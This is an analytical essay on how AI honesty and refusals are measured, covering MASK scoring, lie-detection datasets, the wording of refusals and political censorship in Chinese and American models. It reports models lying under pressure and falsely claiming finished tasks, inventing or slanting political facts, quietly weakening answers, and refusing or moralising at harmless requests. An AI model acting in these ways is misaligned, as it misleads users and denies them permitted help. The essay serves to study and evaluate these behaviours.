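Whether this is lying depends on who will read the text. Someone who asks for a moon-landing conspiracy theory may know it is false, in which case the model isn't deceiving them, though it may be helping them deceive others. In a separate automated audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more honest than earlier models when nobody had asked it to mislead. For example, it less often claimed to have finished a task that it had not. The two results are compatible because MASK mostly measures whether a model states a falsehood under pressure, while the audit also covers unprompted falsehoods. Anthropic has since released a newer version, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

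### Full credit for evasion

A model's honesty score on MASK is 100% minus its lying rate. Evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief count as not lying, so they raise the score as much as honest replies do.

| | Honest | Evasive | Lies | MASK score | Honest share of the replies that assert something |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 10% | 30% | 70 | 67% |
| Model B | 20% | 60% | 20% | 80 | 50% |

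Model B has the higher score, although it tells the truth a third as often as model A and lies half the time when it commits to an answer. The published results contain similar cases. In the next table, "neither" covers evasion, refusal and the absence of a consistent belief, because the published percentages do not separate them.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | MASK score | Honest share of the honest and lying replies |
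|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9 | 51.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4 | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0 | 43.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7% | 33.4% | 38.9% | 66.6 | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.7% | 42.9% | 32.4% | 57.1 | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5 | 32.9% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0 | 18.4% |

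Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have almost the same score, but Claude told the truth more than twice as often. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model whose beliefs were correct only 23.0% of the time, has the highest score of the 32 models. It probably avoided lying in many cases because it had no consistent belief to contradict.

This also affects the study's best-known result, that larger models are no more honest. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between the honesty score and the computing power used in training was −0.60. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so they have more opportunities to lie by MASK's definition. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative, and on the ten-attempt measure it disappeared. They conclude only that honesty does not improve with scale.

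In the discussion under the online announcement, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader proposed scoring only the replies in which a model was honest or lied, as in the last column above:

honest share = honest / (honest + lies)

The reader argued that evasion is neither honest nor clearly dishonest, so it shouldn't count in either direction. The reader also calculated that this score has a weaker negative correlation with accuracy than MASK's own score (−0.57 instead of −0.72), because it removes the advantage of models with few beliefs.

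The researchers' representative defended the original score, arguing that a model that always evades tells no lies and that a measure of lying should reflect this. The representative added that the proposed score drops different examples for each model, so the models no longer face the same test. A model that evades every difficult prompt would be judged only on the easy ones, and could look more honest than a model that attempted them all. The representative called the two approaches equally valid, but acknowledged that MASK records lies of omission as evasion, even though they can leave the user with a false belief.

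One can make the disagreement precise by giving an honest reply 1 point, a lie 0 and an evasive reply some value e in between:

score = honest + e × evasive

MASK sets e, the value of an evasive reply relative to an honest one, at 1. Model A scores 60 + 10e and model B scores 20 + 60e, so B scores higher only if e is above 0.8. With the published figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores higher than Llama 3.1 405B at every value of e from 0 to 1, but lower than Llama 3.2 1B when e is above about 0.71.

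No single value of e suits all of MASK's prompts. When someone asks for disinformation, an open refusal is probably the best reply and deserves full credit. If a company has privately told its assistant about a product defect and a customer asks about it, a refusal avoids a lie but leaves the customer without information they need. When a user asks about a well-known fact, evasion has little justification. Reporting honest, evasive and lying replies separately for each kind of prompt would avoid having to choose one value. Separating open refusals from deflections would be better still, because only an open refusal lets the user know that an answer is missing.

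The choice of score also affects claims about making models more honest. Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful to the system prompt, which raised the score of Llama 2 7B by 12.2 points and that of Llama 2 13B by 8.8. Training the models towards internal activity associated with honesty raised their scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points respectively. Since the score only counts lies, these gains show that the models lied less, but not how often they told the truth instead. Some of the gain may have come from additional refusals.

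Other researchers use "honesty" for a different quantity. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) gives Llama 3.1 8B an honesty score of 20.8 on MASK before any intervention. In the original MASK results, this model was explicitly honest 18.8% of the time and lied 23.5% of the time, so its official score is 76.5. The 2025 paper therefore seems to report the share of explicitly honest replies, which is equivalent to setting e to 0. Its figures for two Qwen models also fit this reading.

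Adjusting Llama's internal activity while it generated replies raised its figure to 38.0. The model told the truth more often, but the increase could have come from fewer lies, fewer evasions or both. The gap between this 38.0 and the official 76.5 does not show that the adjusted model was less honest.

### Data that leave refusals out

Researchers who build lie detectors need examples of lies and honest statements, and refusals fit neither group well. Hollinsworth and colleagues compiled FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, in which the treatment of refusals varies by source.

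In one set of conversations, a model continues a dialogue in which its earlier turns came from either a liar or an honest speaker. Two judge models assess whether its final answer is true, and the researchers discard refusals, mixed answers and cases where the judges disagree. In another set, users ask for figures that no source could supply, such as the exact share of customers who keep a pet-product subscription for six months. Declining to give a number then counts as honest, while inventing one counts as lying. The dataset therefore includes refusals as examples of honesty in the second set but excludes them from the first.

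Discarding unclear replies makes sense when training a detector, which needs reliable labels, but it limits what the accuracy figures show. For a test on 90 politically sensitive questions, Hollinsworth and colleagues had a judge rate from 0 to 100 how likely each reply was to contain a falsehood. They used only replies rated above 90 or below 10. On those replies, every probe had an AUC of at least 98% for all models except the smallest. Most hedged and partial answers were probably rated somewhere in between, so the result doesn't show how well the probes would work on them.

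Hollinsworth and colleagues mainly measure how well detectors work, but they also found that larger Qwen3.5 models produced fewer politically motivated falsehoods. Calculating a lying rate after discarding unclear replies would cause the same problem as with MASK. Model B lies in 20% of all its replies, but in 50% of those left after evasive replies are discarded. Both figures are correct, and readers need to know how many replies were discarded to convert one to the other.

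### The price of a wrong answer

Designers of factual tests must also choose how to score a model that says it doesn't know. The simplest score is the share of questions answered correctly, so a wrong answer and no answer both count as zero. Guessing can't lower this score and will sometimes raise it by luck, so the scoring rewards models for never abstaining.

Other tests deduct points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k, a model that has probability p of being right can expect:

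expected score = p − k(1 − p)

Answering is better than abstaining when the expected score is above zero, which means when p is greater than k / (1 + k). If k is 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and if k is 3, it should be more than 75% likely to be right. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong guess in a pub quiz does almost no harm but a wrong guess about the dose of a medicine could kill someone.

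AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge on 41 topics without web access, subtracts one point for each wrong answer (k = 1). On its public questions, Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 for Claude Mythos 5.1, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. This change isn't visible in the net score, because a model could reach 0.57 by answering 57% of the questions correctly and abstaining on the rest, or by answering all of them and getting 21.5% wrong.

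A model that often abstains can look good or bad depending on how it is scored. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for a factual test in several languages. The model answered incorrectly 12.1% of the time and replied "Unsure" 55.2% of the time. If all its other answers were correct, it was right on 32.7% of the questions, which gives a net score (correct minus incorrect) of 20.6 and an accuracy of 73% when it gave an answer. The digest describes the model as well calibrated because it tended to reply "Unsure" rather than answer incorrectly. But it left more than half the questions unanswered, and some users might have preferred a model that guessed more often.

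The table shows how many points each scoring method gives for the three possible outcomes.

| Score | True or honest answer | No answer | Wrong answer or lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| MASK honesty score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explicitly honest share on MASK | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the four scores, only MASK gives a model nothing extra for answering truthfully instead of not answering. The two that give 0 points for both silence and falsehood have the opposite fault, because they don't reward a model for declining to say something false. AA-Omniscience ranks the three outcomes in the order most users would probably choose, but it has only one category for abstentions. If a model knows the answer but refuses to give it on safety grounds, a grader would most likely record an abstention, and the model would appear not to know it.

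## The reasons and wording of refusals

Two refusals can be equally open about declining but treat the user very differently. "I can't help with that" gives no reason, while "I can't help with that, because what you're planning is wrong" accuses the user of bad intentions, which is insulting if the user was working on a school project. A refusal rate counts both replies the same way.

Pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, explains the difference with the idea of face. The sociologist Erving Goffman used this word for the social image a person claims in front of others. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later divided it into positive face, the wish to be thought well of, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. A refusal threatens both, since it rejects what the other person wanted and stops them from getting it. Criticising the request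 increases the threat. Speakers can reduce it by apologising, hedging or explaining, though this does some damage to their own image.

### Three layers of coding

Li and colleagues used this theory to code replies in three layers. The first, described earlier, records whether the reply does all, part or none of the task. If it does none, the second layer records the main reason given. The table shows the four possible reasons, with invented refusals to answer the question about igniting a firework display.

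| Reason | Sample refusal | Where it places responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I can't help with that." | Nowhere |
| Inability | "I can't give you that figure, because I have no data on igniters." | The model's limits |
| Policy | "My guidelines don't allow me to give ignition figures." | The rules the model follows |
| Ethics | "I can't give you that figure, because it could help someone build a bomb." | The requested act |

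If a reply gives several reasons, coders record the one closest to the refusal phrase. They don't count "As an AI" as a reason by itself.

The third layer covers wording. Coders note whether the reply refuses directly or leaves the user to infer the refusal, and which of 11 further features it contains. For example, "I'm sorry, but I can't give you that figure. Playing with explosives is irresponsible. I can help you find a licensed display company instead" contains an apology, moral disapproval and an offer of an alternative. If the reply also listed display companies, coders would record a separate feature for providing the alternative.

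A refusal can give an ethical reason without expressing disapproval of the user. Any appeal to harm or illegality counts as an ethical reason, so the table's example of an ethical refusal qualifies even though it accuses nobody. Among refusals from GPT-5.3, 87% gave an ethical reason and 61% expressed disapproval.

### What the models wrote

Li and colleagues took 132 of their 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of safety refusals, and 68 from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The prompts cover 14 categories of harm, with at least ten in each. The 16 models include four counted twice, once with extended reasoning before the answer and once without, so there are 12 distinct models. Of the 3,200 replies, 2,461 were messages that did none of the task, and only these were coded for reason and wording.

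The models gave an ethical reason in 70% of these replies, no reason in 23%, a policy in 6% and an inability in 1%. They refused directly in 90%, offered an alternative in 55% and provided one in 39%. The table shows the results for each model without extended reasoning.

| Model | No reason | Ethical reason | Apology | Moral disapproval | Alternative offered | Alternative delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
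| GPT-4o | 92% | 8% | 94% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 73% | 40% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 87% | 4% | 61% | 85% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 89% | 40% | 88% | 76% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 89% | 0% | 78% | 56% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 92% | 1% | 82% | 71% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 75% | 4% | 91% | 13% | 67% |
| Grok 4.20 | 10% | 77% | 25% | 78% | 56% | 33% |
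| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 21% | 0% | 11% | 33% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 18% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 87% | 14% | 84% | 57% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 75% | 61% | 72% | 52% | 45% |

Some models give a reason for refusing much less often than others. GPT-4o and the two Llama models, all released in 2024, produced 390 of the 567 refusals without a reason. GPT-4o used the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request," in 72% of its refusals without a reason. Excluding these three models raises the overall share of refusals with an ethical reason from 70% to 84% and lowers the share with no reason to 9%.

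Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed disapproval most often, but also delivered alternatives most often. The Qwen models were the least direct, leaving the user to infer the refusal in 22% to 34% of cases. Extended reasoning made little difference on average, but with it the share of Qwen3-32B's refusals that gave no reason fell from 18% to 9%.

Li and colleagues compared models from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, over time and found that apologies had almost disappeared from their refusals. Models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was between 0% and 4%. The trend isn't industry-wide, since the Llama models never apologised and Qwen3-32B did so in 61% of refusals.

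Li and colleagues suggest that recent safety training may be making refusals more judgemental. Disapproval rose from 4% in OpenAI's GPT-4o to 61% in GPT-5.3, which fits this account, but it fell from 88% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 78% in Sonnet 4.6. Zappavigna's (2025) linguistic study of chatbot refusals, *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that they tended to open apologetically and then raise the moral stakes. The newer models from both companies mostly leave out the apologetic opening.

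The wording also depends on the subject. Refusals about suicide and self-harm contained the most empathy and the least disapproval, but about 40% of them still expressed disapproval, compared with about 62% of all refusals (calculated from the figures for each model). Li and colleagues consider 40% too high because people who think about self-harm often already feel ashamed, and under British clinical guidance, professionals should be non-judgemental.

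The 40% figure comes from only 15 prompts, and the label covers descriptions of the act as harmful as well as criticism of the person. One example in the judge model's instructions was a reply that called self-harm "a destructive behavior" while urging the user to look after themselves. Some readers would take that as a warning and others as a reproach, and the label doesn't separate the two readings.

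An empathetic refusal can also come across as an accusation. When asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and recommended a mental health professional to anyone having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such concern implies the user is ill, and may provoke them as much as open criticism would.

### Which features the judge could recognise

Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge and compared its labels with the final human labels on 77 refusals. They then repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, whose filter blocked a few of the replies. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each judge.

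| What the judge had to recognise | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for refusing | 0.860 | 0.808 |
| Direct refusal | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| Apology | 0.925 | 0.959 |
| Empathy | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| Alternative offered | 0.917 | 0.942 |
| Moral disapproval | 0.791 | 0.880 |
| Statement of a general moral principle | 0.648 | 1.000 |
| Praise for or agreement with the user | 0.646 | 0.489 |
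| Alternative delivered | 0.605 | 0.780 |
| Suggestion of a morally better course | 0.585 | 0.237 |
| Explanation placed before the refusal | 0.552 | −0.019 |

The findings on reasons, apologies and disapproval therefore rest on fairly reliable labels. The 39% for delivered alternatives is less certain, since GPT-5.5 mislabelled about one refusal in six on this feature. The evidence that models moralise is weakest for suggestions of a morally better course, because Claude recognised only 6 of the 20 that human coders found and labelled the other 14 as alternatives that the model had offered or delivered. The low scores for explanations matter less, because explanations were so rare in the sample that one or two mistakes could change kappa substantially.

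The two human coders agreed perfectly on the reasons and almost perfectly on the wording (average kappa 0.953). Both were study authors who had refined the definitions together over three rounds of practice, so newcomers would probably agree less often. The general pattern also held when Li and colleagues retested 13 of the models with 262 prompts, about half of them new. The rates for the wording features had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the original rates.

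### How users react

Li and colleagues did not measure how users react to refusals, but other researchers have. In *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), participants found brief refusals without a reason more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than informative ones.

*Let Them Down Easy!* measured the size of such effects with 480 participants in the United States, who gave 3,840 sets of ratings on scales from 1 to 7. Participants read neutral questions, such as how to make fire without matches, imagined having a harmless or malicious motive for asking, and then rated prewritten replies. Each average below is the score for a full answer plus the published effect of that kind of reply.

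| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.96 | 5.35 |
| Vague answer that doesn't mention holding anything back | 4.11 | 3.41 | 5.34 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.51 | 4.25 |
| Refusal that redirects to a related topic | 2.78 | 4.57 | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 3.60 | 2.72 |

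Adding a reason to a bare refusal raised satisfaction by 0.77 points and perceived transparency by 1.53. Redirecting the user raised satisfaction about as much but had a smaller effect on perceived transparency.

The researchers recommend the vague answer, which they call partial compliance, because participants liked it far more than any refusal. But this answer was meant to look cooperative while leaving out the useful part, and participants rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that openly gave its reason. Participants who didn't notice the omission had no reason to object to it. A developer who trained a model to maximise such ratings could end up with one that silently weakens its answers, which both Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit.

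Ratings of ethical appropriateness have a similar problem, since the kind of reply explained about 22% of their variation and the motive for asking explained 0.04%. Participants mostly approved of receiving an answer, even when they were supposed to be planning something malicious. The questions were also so innocuous (one was about the benefits of a balanced diet) that any refusal would have seemed absurd. The penalty for refusing may be smaller when requests are plainly dangerous.

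*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons of replies to real requests on Chatbot Arena, a site where people enter a prompt, read replies from two models, and choose the better one or declare a tie. A classifier sorted refusals into ethical ones, which cited safety, law or morality, and technical ones, which cited a limitation of the model. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. After adjustment for the models and for the length and relevance of the replies, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points and a technical one by 21.4.

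This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing moralising refusals, but it is indirect, because many ethical refusals don't criticise anyone and the people who receive them have usually asked for different things from people who receive technical ones. Ethical refusals also did better when they seemed justified. They won 11% of the time when an automatic filter had flagged the prompt as harmful and 7% when it hadn't, and 70% of ethical refusals were replies to unflagged prompts. Some of the resentment may therefore be about being refused at all.

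Among ethical refusals, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a 9-point rise in the win rate, and a similar increase in how closely the refusal matched the prompt's topic was associated with a 1.6-point rise. Longer refusals may contain reasons, alternatives or both, and Pasch did not separate these.

Explaining refusals seems to improve satisfaction less when refusals are frequent. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions with prewritten replies. None, two or four of the replies were refusals, depending on the group. Some groups saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", while others also read that the system had found too little information or conflicting information. With two refusals, the explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. With four,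 the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant.

Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. This shows that satisfaction is a weak guide to what a model should do. The result may not apply to refusals on safety grounds, because in these refusals the model said it didn't know the answer.

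### Less judgement without less clarity

Li and colleagues conclude that models should draw clear boundaries and offer safe alternatives without moral condescension. They also treat directness and the absence of hedging as signs that models do little to protect the user's face. That reading is disputable, because a direct refusal benefits the user in ways a softened one does not.

A user who reads "I'm not sure I can help with that" may try several more versions of the request before realising that the model won't answer. A gentle change of subject can be even harder to recognise as a refusal. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, a study of refusals in mental health support, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people and then interviewed six users and ten professionals. One user had felt ashamed when the model refused outright, but came to prefer such refusals because she could tell what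 was happening. She used the word "camouflaged" to describe softer refusals contained in an apparently normal reply.

People often help each other save face with excuses, such as claiming to be busy to get out of a dinner, but a model can't do this honestly. The same user liked the companion app Replika's message that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic" because it put the blame on the app. But if the company had decided to block the topic, the message would be misleading. Pasch's results suggest a similar temptation to give a false excuse, because users penalise a claimed inability less than an ethical objection. When a model refuses because an answer could hurt someone, the honest explanation is to say so, even if a user likes it less.

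A refusal can be direct and give its reason without criticising the user. GPT-4o refused directly 90% of the time and expressed disapproval in only 4% of refusals, though it mostly gave no reason at all. Developers may also be able to change the tone of a refusal without changing the decision. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that different adjustments to the internal activity of three small open-weight models increased refusals by similar amounts but produced different styles of refusal.

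Whether disapproval is excessive depends on the request. The test by Li and colleagues included 25 prompts about the sexual exploitation of children, and few people would object to a model condemning those. A safety classifier had labelled all 200 prompts unsafe, so the study doesn't show how often models scold people who asked for something harmless. Disapproval wrongs those people most, because they are falsely accused as well as mistakenly refused.

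The case for removing disapproval from refusals is strongest when requests involve self-harm. A therapist in the study by Tang and colleagues warned that a depressed person could take a refusal as proof that "even the AI doesn't want to help me." Participants asked for wording that doesn't blame the user and for a way to keep talking. None suggested the model should provide dangerous information. The professionals generally supported referring users to human care, and one user who had been angry at such a referral later decided ChatGPT had been right.

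These interviews show that some people feel shamed by refusals, but not how many people do or which words cause it. An experiment could test the effect of wording by giving everyone the same refusal, reason and alternative, and adding a sentence of disapproval for half of them. For people in distress, it would be better to measure whether they then seek help than whether they liked the reply.

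## Political questions and evasions that refusal counts miss

A model asked about a massacre that a government denies may refuse openly. It may instead change the subject, repeat the government's account or invent an event, and a test that detects only refusals counts all three as answers. Researchers have studied these evasions most closely in models from China, where the law requires developers to restrict political content. American models also treat political requests unevenly, including requests about China.

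### Refusals and wrong answers about Chinese politics

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested whether Chinese models withhold more than others by asking four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The topics came from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

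When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. A program counted short replies with phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I don't know" as refusals, so the figures include some admissions of ignorance and miss long refusals. Its labels matched those of people and other models more than 90% of the time. Each conversation contained all the questions in random order, so one refusal may have made others more likely, as happened in Gupta's test of ambiguous prompts.

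Chinese models might refuse more because their training text says little about these events, or because their developers serve a different market. Pan and Xu looked for signs of both. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive political questions than on the sensitive ones. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model tested that came out before the rules took effect, refused least, though its academic origins might also explain this. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation is probably an important cause, but that an observational comparison of nine models can't prove it.

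Political filtering can also affect people who have no interest in politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

Pan and Xu also measured how often answers conveyed none of the key facts, which was about 22% for DeepSeek, 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, and 6% to 10% for the American models they could compare. Some of these answers disputed the question, for example by saying that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, as when a description of internet censorship mentioned only lawful management. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

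An invented biography may come from ignorance instead of censorship, and the American models' error rate is a rough estimate of how often this happens. DeepSeek's error rate is at least twice as high. BaiChuan refused far more often than DeepSeek but gave far fewer completely wrong answers, so comparing only their refusal rates exaggerates the difference between them.

### The same request about different countries

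A model that refuses many political requests may simply be cautious about everything. To test for something more specific, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, held the request fixed and changed only its political details. They wrote 216 lawful, nonviolent requests from "an ordinary citizen" on 18 topics, such as the minimum wage or election procedures. Three things varied:

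- The request concerned Chinese cities, foreign cities or fictional ones.
- The user wanted help organising other people, for instance in a petition or strike, or help with a solo task such as writing an opinion piece.
- The user supported or opposed the government's policy.

Liu and colleagues sent the requests to four Chinese models, four American ones and two small open-weight ones. The table shows how often each group refused in English.

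| Models | About China | About a foreign country | About a fictional place | Organising others | Solo task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

For the Chinese models, naming Chinese cities instead of foreign ones raised the refusal rate by 62 percentage points. Kimi K2.6, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for the same petition in China it directed the user to official channels. Asking for help with organising others raised the refusal rate by 27 points, and asking for help with opposing the government raised it by 15. Even when the user wanted to organise support for the government, the Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests.

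This pattern resembles earlier findings on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were more restrictive, refusing 42% of requests for solo criticism of a policy. They don't seem to have confused criticism with organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the requests, three of the four correctly labelled solo criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify most requests to organise people in China.

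The effect of the country varied less between models than the effect of organising. All four Chinese models refused more requests about China, by 38 to 79 points. Organising raised refusals by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen3.8 Max and only 19 for Kimi, and made almost no difference for DeepSeek. Organising a harmless community event, such as a book drive, also raised refusals by 8 points, so a small part of the effect may not be political.

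American models showed the same tendencies more weakly. They refused more than a fifth of the requests about China but almost none about other countries. Opposition to the government affected their refusals only when the user wanted to organise people. Chinese law doesn't bind American developers, so it can't directly cause these refusals. The models might have learned the caution from their training text or from safety training meant to protect users. Liu and colleagues could not separate such causes for either group of models.

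Liu and colleagues then repeated the test on the Chinese models in Chinese. The effect of organising stayed about the same, at 29 points, but the gap between requests about China and those about foreign countries shrank to 18 points. They attribute part of this change to the models deflecting requests instead of refusing them. They report that 23% of political replies in Chinese redirected the user, gave heavily qualified help or otherwise avoided the request without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. When they counted these replies as failures to help, the gap widened from 18 to 32 points.

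The 23% figure covers replies that gave some of the requested help, so they are partial answers rather than pure evasions. Under the paper's coding rules, a reply that only sends the user to official channels already counts as a refusal. The label is also unreliable. In the English data, one AI reviewer gave it to 383 of 3,436 replies and the other to 30, and they agreed on only five. The Chinese labels come from the same kind of AI review, and nobody has yet resolved the disagreements. The models plausibly hedge more in Chinese, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

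### Slanted answers in place of refusals

A model can also answer every question and still give the user a government's version of events. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) had a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate this slant in replies to 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese on topics such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. The scale ran from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure Chinese Communist Party talking points). The table shows the results for three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

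| Model | Release | Refusals out of 16 | Average slant of the other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Frank describes this as a fall in refusals from 25% to 0 over three generations while slant rose to its maximum. But 25% was the middle generation's rate, so refusals rose before they fell, and the fall was a difference of four prompts. The judge also labelled two of Qwen3.5-9B's replies as partial refusals. Since even the oldest model gave heavily slanted answers, the results are weak evidence that slant replaced refusal. They do show that a model can refuse nothing and still not appear neutral.

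The invented figures below show how a refusal rate could hide such a change. Each version of a model responds to the same 100 political questions.

| Reply | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question with the relevant facts | 65 | 50 |
| Openly refuses | 25 | 5 |
| Deflects | 5 | 20 |
| Gives an official account in place of the facts | 5 | 25 |
| **Questions left unanswered** | **35** | **50** |

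The refusal rate falls from 25% to 5%, even though the newer version leaves 50 questions unanswered, up from 35. Users also have less chance to notice, because the newer version openly declines only 5 of those 50 questions, while the older one openly declined 25 of its 35.

Frank also had people label Chinese-language replies from four small models by category. A reply could belong to several categories, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

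| Model | Refusal | Accurate | Evasive | Wrong facts | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 12% | 88% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 0% | 34% | 59% | 19% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 0% | 0% | 41% | 34% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 0% | 3% | 12% | 22% | 94% |

Frank sees four distinct strategies: propaganda from Qwen, fabrication from DeepSeek, facts from GLM and deflection from Microsoft's Phi. Only GLM, the most accurate of the four, ever refused, so a refusal count would treat the other three as identical and make GLM look like the only model that withholds anything. Most of DeepSeek's replies were also propaganda, so they resemble Qwen's more than Frank's description suggests.

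Each row covers 32 replies but only 16 different prompts. Two coders agreed perfectly on refusals and well on propaganda (kappa 0.79), but only modestly on evasion (0.40). Phi's 59% evasion rate is therefore one of the least certain figures in the table. Frank's automatic count gives Phi four refusals out of 16, where the human coders found none. All these models are small enough to run on a good home computer, and the companies' main products may behave differently.

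Testing with only a few prompts can give misleading results. Frank compared how often models censored questions about topics sensitive in China with how often they censored matched questions about Western events, such as the Kent State shootings. With eight prompts of each kind, Moonshot's Kimi K2 censored the Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often, while Baidu's ERNIE appeared to censor the Western ones 50 points more often. With 32 prompts of each kind, Kimi's gap shrank to 9 points, and ERNIE censored the Chinese topics 74 points more often. In this larger test, 29 of the 38 models with usable results had a gap of no more than 10 points. Four had gaps above 20 points: ERNIE, Qwen3-8B, Amazon's Nova, and a model from the Chinese company Meituan. Nova was the only American model of the four.

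Non-Chinese models also show slant. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

### Protest flyers and critical poems

In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies for its paper *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Researchers asked each model for a protest flyer against a leader or institution and a limerick satirising the same target. They chose targets from five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). They repeated every prompt five times, in English, through cloud services with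 the optional safety filters turned off.

On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the others. AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent*, a commentary from an American think tank, gives a rate of 45% for China. Refusal rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Places that allow criticism | Places that punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
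| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

An American model has the largest gap in this table. GPT-5.2 refused often, but at almost the same rate for both groups. Claude Opus 4.1, which isn't in the table, refused 47.5% of requests about Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States combined, so it was reluctant to criticise almost any government.

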